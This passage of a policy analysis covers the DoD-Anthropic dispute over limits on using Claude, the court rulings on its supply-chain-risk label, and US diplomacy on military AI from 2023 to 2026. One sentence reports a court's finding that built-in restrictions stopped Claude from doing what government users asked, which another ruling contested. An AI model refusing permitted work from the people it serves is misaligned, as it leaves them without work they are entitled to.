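Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had been a close partner. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. DoD had also given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred DoD from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

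DoD began asking for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before Hegseth made it a general rule. It was then negotiating with Anthropic to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD staff access to commercial models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

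Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. The company also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and said that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that DoD makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

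DoD's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that DoD had many other suppliers and that they would never have a veto over it. DoD could reasonably worry about a supplier disputing the terms of use during an operation. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), a disagreement had already arisen over whether the contract allowed DoD to use Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

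Anthropic's point about reliability resembles DoD's principle that each system should have clearly defined uses and be tested for those uses. Anthropic and DoD disagreed mainly about whether the supplier or the government should decide which uses are safe enough.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose DoD to threats such as spying or sabotage. DoD cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor.

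DoD punished Anthropic for its refusal, whereas Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had given it a reason to write ethical principles. Many of the outside groups that the tenet was meant to bring closer took Anthropic's side in court, including four technology trade associations, a law professor, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of Google and OpenAI acting in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their briefs do not show that companies stopped working with DoD, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that some were willing to accept his terms.

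DoD had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government. DoD had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after calling the company a threat. But Lin said that DoD was free to choose its suppliers, so her ruling does not force it to accept limits on use.

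On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that DoD had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case and found that the agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model. According to her ruling, the limits on DoD's version existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

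In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under the majority's reading, other suppliers that openly insist on limits could also be designated supply chain risks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

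The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

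## US diplomacy on military AI since February 2023

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. Reuters (2023) reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join the United States in "implementing international norms". Hicks had set a similar aim for the ecosystem tenet in 2021, so the Declaration is the obvious place to look for the tenet's influence on diplomacy.

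### The Declaration and its endorsers

The Declaration is a set of voluntary guidelines for all military uses of AI, from weapons to payroll software. It creates no new legal duties, which suited the US position in the United Nations' long-running talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Most states in those talks wanted a binding agreement, but the United States opposed one and in 2021 had proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to an article in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Campaigners for a treaty disliked the Declaration because it was not binding. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

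The first version of the US declaration on military AI listed 12 practices, and months later the United States still had not announced any endorsers. The revised version of November 2023 has ten measures and is weaker in places. The February version called for systems that could be disengaged or deactivated if they behaved in unintended ways, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November version gives switching a system off as one example of a suitable safeguard. The drafters also removed a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI, and a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise together in 2022.

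These cuts probably made the text easier to accept. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. The total reached 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and almost 60, including the United States, by October 2024 (Department of Defense, *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*).

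Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The text sets no deadline for this and provides for no outside checks.

The endorsers held their first full meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, although only 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsers planned three working groups, which the United States would chair together with Canada, Austria, Portugal and Bahrain.

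This work stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Governments can still follow the ten measures on their own. But the endorsers had also promised to continue their discussions and refine the measures together, and no other country appears to have taken over the organising.

### Where the wording came from

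Much of the text comes from DoD's five ethical principles of 2020. The table compares each principle with the matching part of the November 2023 version.

| DoD principle | What DoD requires of itself | Matching measure in the Declaration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable | Relevant personnel "exercise appropriate care" | Accountability appears only in the introduction |
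| Equitable | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | One adjective |
| Traceable | Staff understand the system, and an auditor could check its methods, data sources and documents | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documents are transparent and auditable | A separate measure covers users' understanding |
| Reliable | Clearly defined uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's service | "Explicit, well-defined uses", with tests of the same three qualities throughout the life cycle | Extra checks for systems that keep learning |
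| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch them off | Safeguards against failure, "such as" these abilities | The abilities are examples, not requirements |

Six of the Declaration's ten measures correspond to the Department's five principles, because the drafters split the Reliable principle in two. The measures on auditable methods and well-defined uses match the principles closely. The measure on the ability to disengage a system was closer to the principles in the February version than in the November version.

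The apparent match on audits matters less to allies than it seems to, because the audits are for a country's own defence staff. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the measure gives outsiders no right to examine a system. It therefore does not help an ally that wants to know how the Americans tested a model, although sharing such information was one of the practical reasons for working with allies on Responsible AI.

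Shawn Steene, a DoD adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, an army legal adviser who did not, confirm that the Declaration's measure on bias came from the DoD's Equitable principle. They also note that the measure resembles a principle NATO adopted in 2021, which uses the word "proactive", as the Declaration does. The drafters may have borrowed NATO's version, which many of the countries they hoped to recruit had already accepted.

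NATO's principles resemble DoD's. Michael Horowitz, who ran the emerging capabilities office in DoD's policy organisation, said in June 2023 that this was "not an accident" (Clark, *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*). He attributed the likeness largely to common values and also argued that American leadership was driving partner countries' policies, but he did not say that NATO had copied DoD. The Pathway cannot explain the resemblance, because DoD published that plan eight months after NATO adopted its principles.

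### Did the tenet lead to the Declaration?

The shared wording is good evidence that DoD's principles shaped the Declaration, but it is not much evidence that the ecosystem tenet did. DoD adopted the principles more than a year before Hicks wrote the tenet, and the tenet contains no rules on testing or bias that diplomats could have copied. If the tenet had an effect, it would have been on the decision to seek international support for such rules. But DoD had already promised in 2018 to share its ethical guidelines with other countries, and the State Department had its own reason to want a voluntary text, as an alternative to a treaty.

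Some evidence does suggest a link between the tenet and the diplomacy. DoD's policy office, where Steene and Horowitz worked, had a seat on the Working Council that drafted the Pathway, so the office would have known about the tenet. Horowitz also listed the Responsible AI strategy and pathway among the policies underpinning the US commitment to lead the international discussion. This is the closest any DoD official involved in the diplomacy came to crediting the plan, but he was referring to the whole plan rather than the tenet specifically.

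Steene and Jenks cite the Pathway once, to explain what "appropriate care" means. The passage they quote is about managing risk while DoD develops and buys AI, which is the subject of the acquisition tenet rather than the ecosystem tenet.

In a rival account, the Declaration derives from DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. DoD issued the directive in 2012 and published an update on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration's launch in The Hague. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight of "high-consequence applications" described in the Declaration. Steene worked in autonomous weapons policy, and the Declaration's title includes the word "autonomy".

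However, the directive covers only weapons, while the Declaration covers all military AI, and senior oversight is only one of its ten measures. Sasha Baker, then DoD's acting policy chief, said that the Declaration built on both the department's ethical AI principles and its policies on autonomous weapons, Vergun reported. Her account fits the text better than tracing the Declaration to either source alone, because most of the measures resemble the principles and the directive offers a model for one of the others.

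Some of the countries that endorsed the Declaration also belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense. When the number of endorsers reached 45 in November 2023, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post named ten of them as leading countries in AI development, including Britain, Japan and Singapore. All ten belonged to the Partnership, so their officials had spent years discussing responsible AI with DoD, which may have made it easier to win their governments' support. But they were also close American allies or partners, and might have endorsed the Declaration without those meetings. Most of the other endorsers had never belonged to the Partnership.

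### Seoul and the United Nations

The first REAIM summit had produced its own nonbinding call to action, which representatives of 57 governments supported, including those of the United States and China. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which was also nonbinding.

AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the Seoul text covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a subject the United States had dropped from its Declaration a year earlier. According to Just Security, this was China's main objection.

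The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report on AI in the military domain. In August 2025 the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process on the subject, and a second resolution that autumn called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

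In October 2025 the United States voted against the second resolution. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology and over American forces. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution only arranged a meeting, so the objection was mainly to where the process might lead. That fear had some basis, since the Just Security article also said that the Geneva talks could prepare the way for a formal UN working group.

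In 2023 the United States voted for a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that it passed by 164 votes to five, with Russia voting against and China abstaining. The resolution asked for views and a report but did not start negotiations on a treaty.

In 2025, every nuclear power voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The United States had proposed human control over nuclear decisions in the February 2023 version of the Declaration, but supporting the principle in a voluntary text evidently did not commit it to supporting UN work on the subject.

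### A Coruña, February 2026

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, less than a month after DoD rejected usage limits on lawful military work in its new AI strategy. The United States attended, but neither it nor China endorsed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action". By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The number had risen to 40 by 26 February, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45.

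The document sets out 20 voluntary principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and staff training. Signatories also agree to share information about their national oversight where security allows. Much of this resembles DoD's ethical principles, which were still in force. The Spanish text lists reliability, unintended bias and traceability among the problems that better testing and assurance could address.

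The United States gave no public reason for not endorsing the document, and no other government had officially explained its decision either, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). The article suggests that the more detailed measures put countries off. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, likewise told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable with concrete policies. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate over joint agreements.

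These explanations are more useful for understanding the 50 countries that held back at the close as a group than the United States in particular. The best guide to the United States' thinking is its statement at the UN four months earlier, which suggests that it objected to international rule-making on military AI even where it already applied similar rules to itself.

Thirteen of the 15 US partners in the AI Partnership for Defense are on Spain's list, although the United States is not. Ten of them founded the partnership with the United States, and the other three, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, joined in 2021. Estonia and Israel, also founding members, are not on the list.

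This shows that support for shared principles among the Partnership's members did not depend on Washington, but not that the Partnership created that support. As a rough comparison, nine of the ten NATO allies in the Partnership, excluding the United States, endorsed the document, as did 15 of the 21 allies outside it. The difference is small, and the JAIC had chosen its first partners from the countries keenest to work with it, so they may have cared more about responsible AI from the start.

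The absences of Israel and Estonia are also weak evidence about the Partnership. Israel had not endorsed the call to action in The Hague, so its position in 2026 was not new. Estonia's neighbours Latvia and Lithuania are also missing from the list, which may reflect a regional concern.

### Talks with China

The United States continued to discuss military AI with China directly. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had declined to endorse the same idea two months earlier, when it rejected the Seoul text at a summit of nearly 100 countries.

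President Trump resumed the talks during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither arrangement is specifically military. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

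Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as meaning that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second description is narrower, because a drone strike on a single vehicle involves a military decision, but few people would call it a major operation.

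*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work. As Bessent describes it, the agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but its vagueness makes it harder to hold either government to it.

There is no evidence that the ecosystem tenet contributed to these talks. China was never a member of the Partnership, and Bessent described the agreement as a personal achievement of the two presidents, without mentioning DoD's Responsible AI programme. Nine months earlier, the United States had declined to endorse a written text on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.
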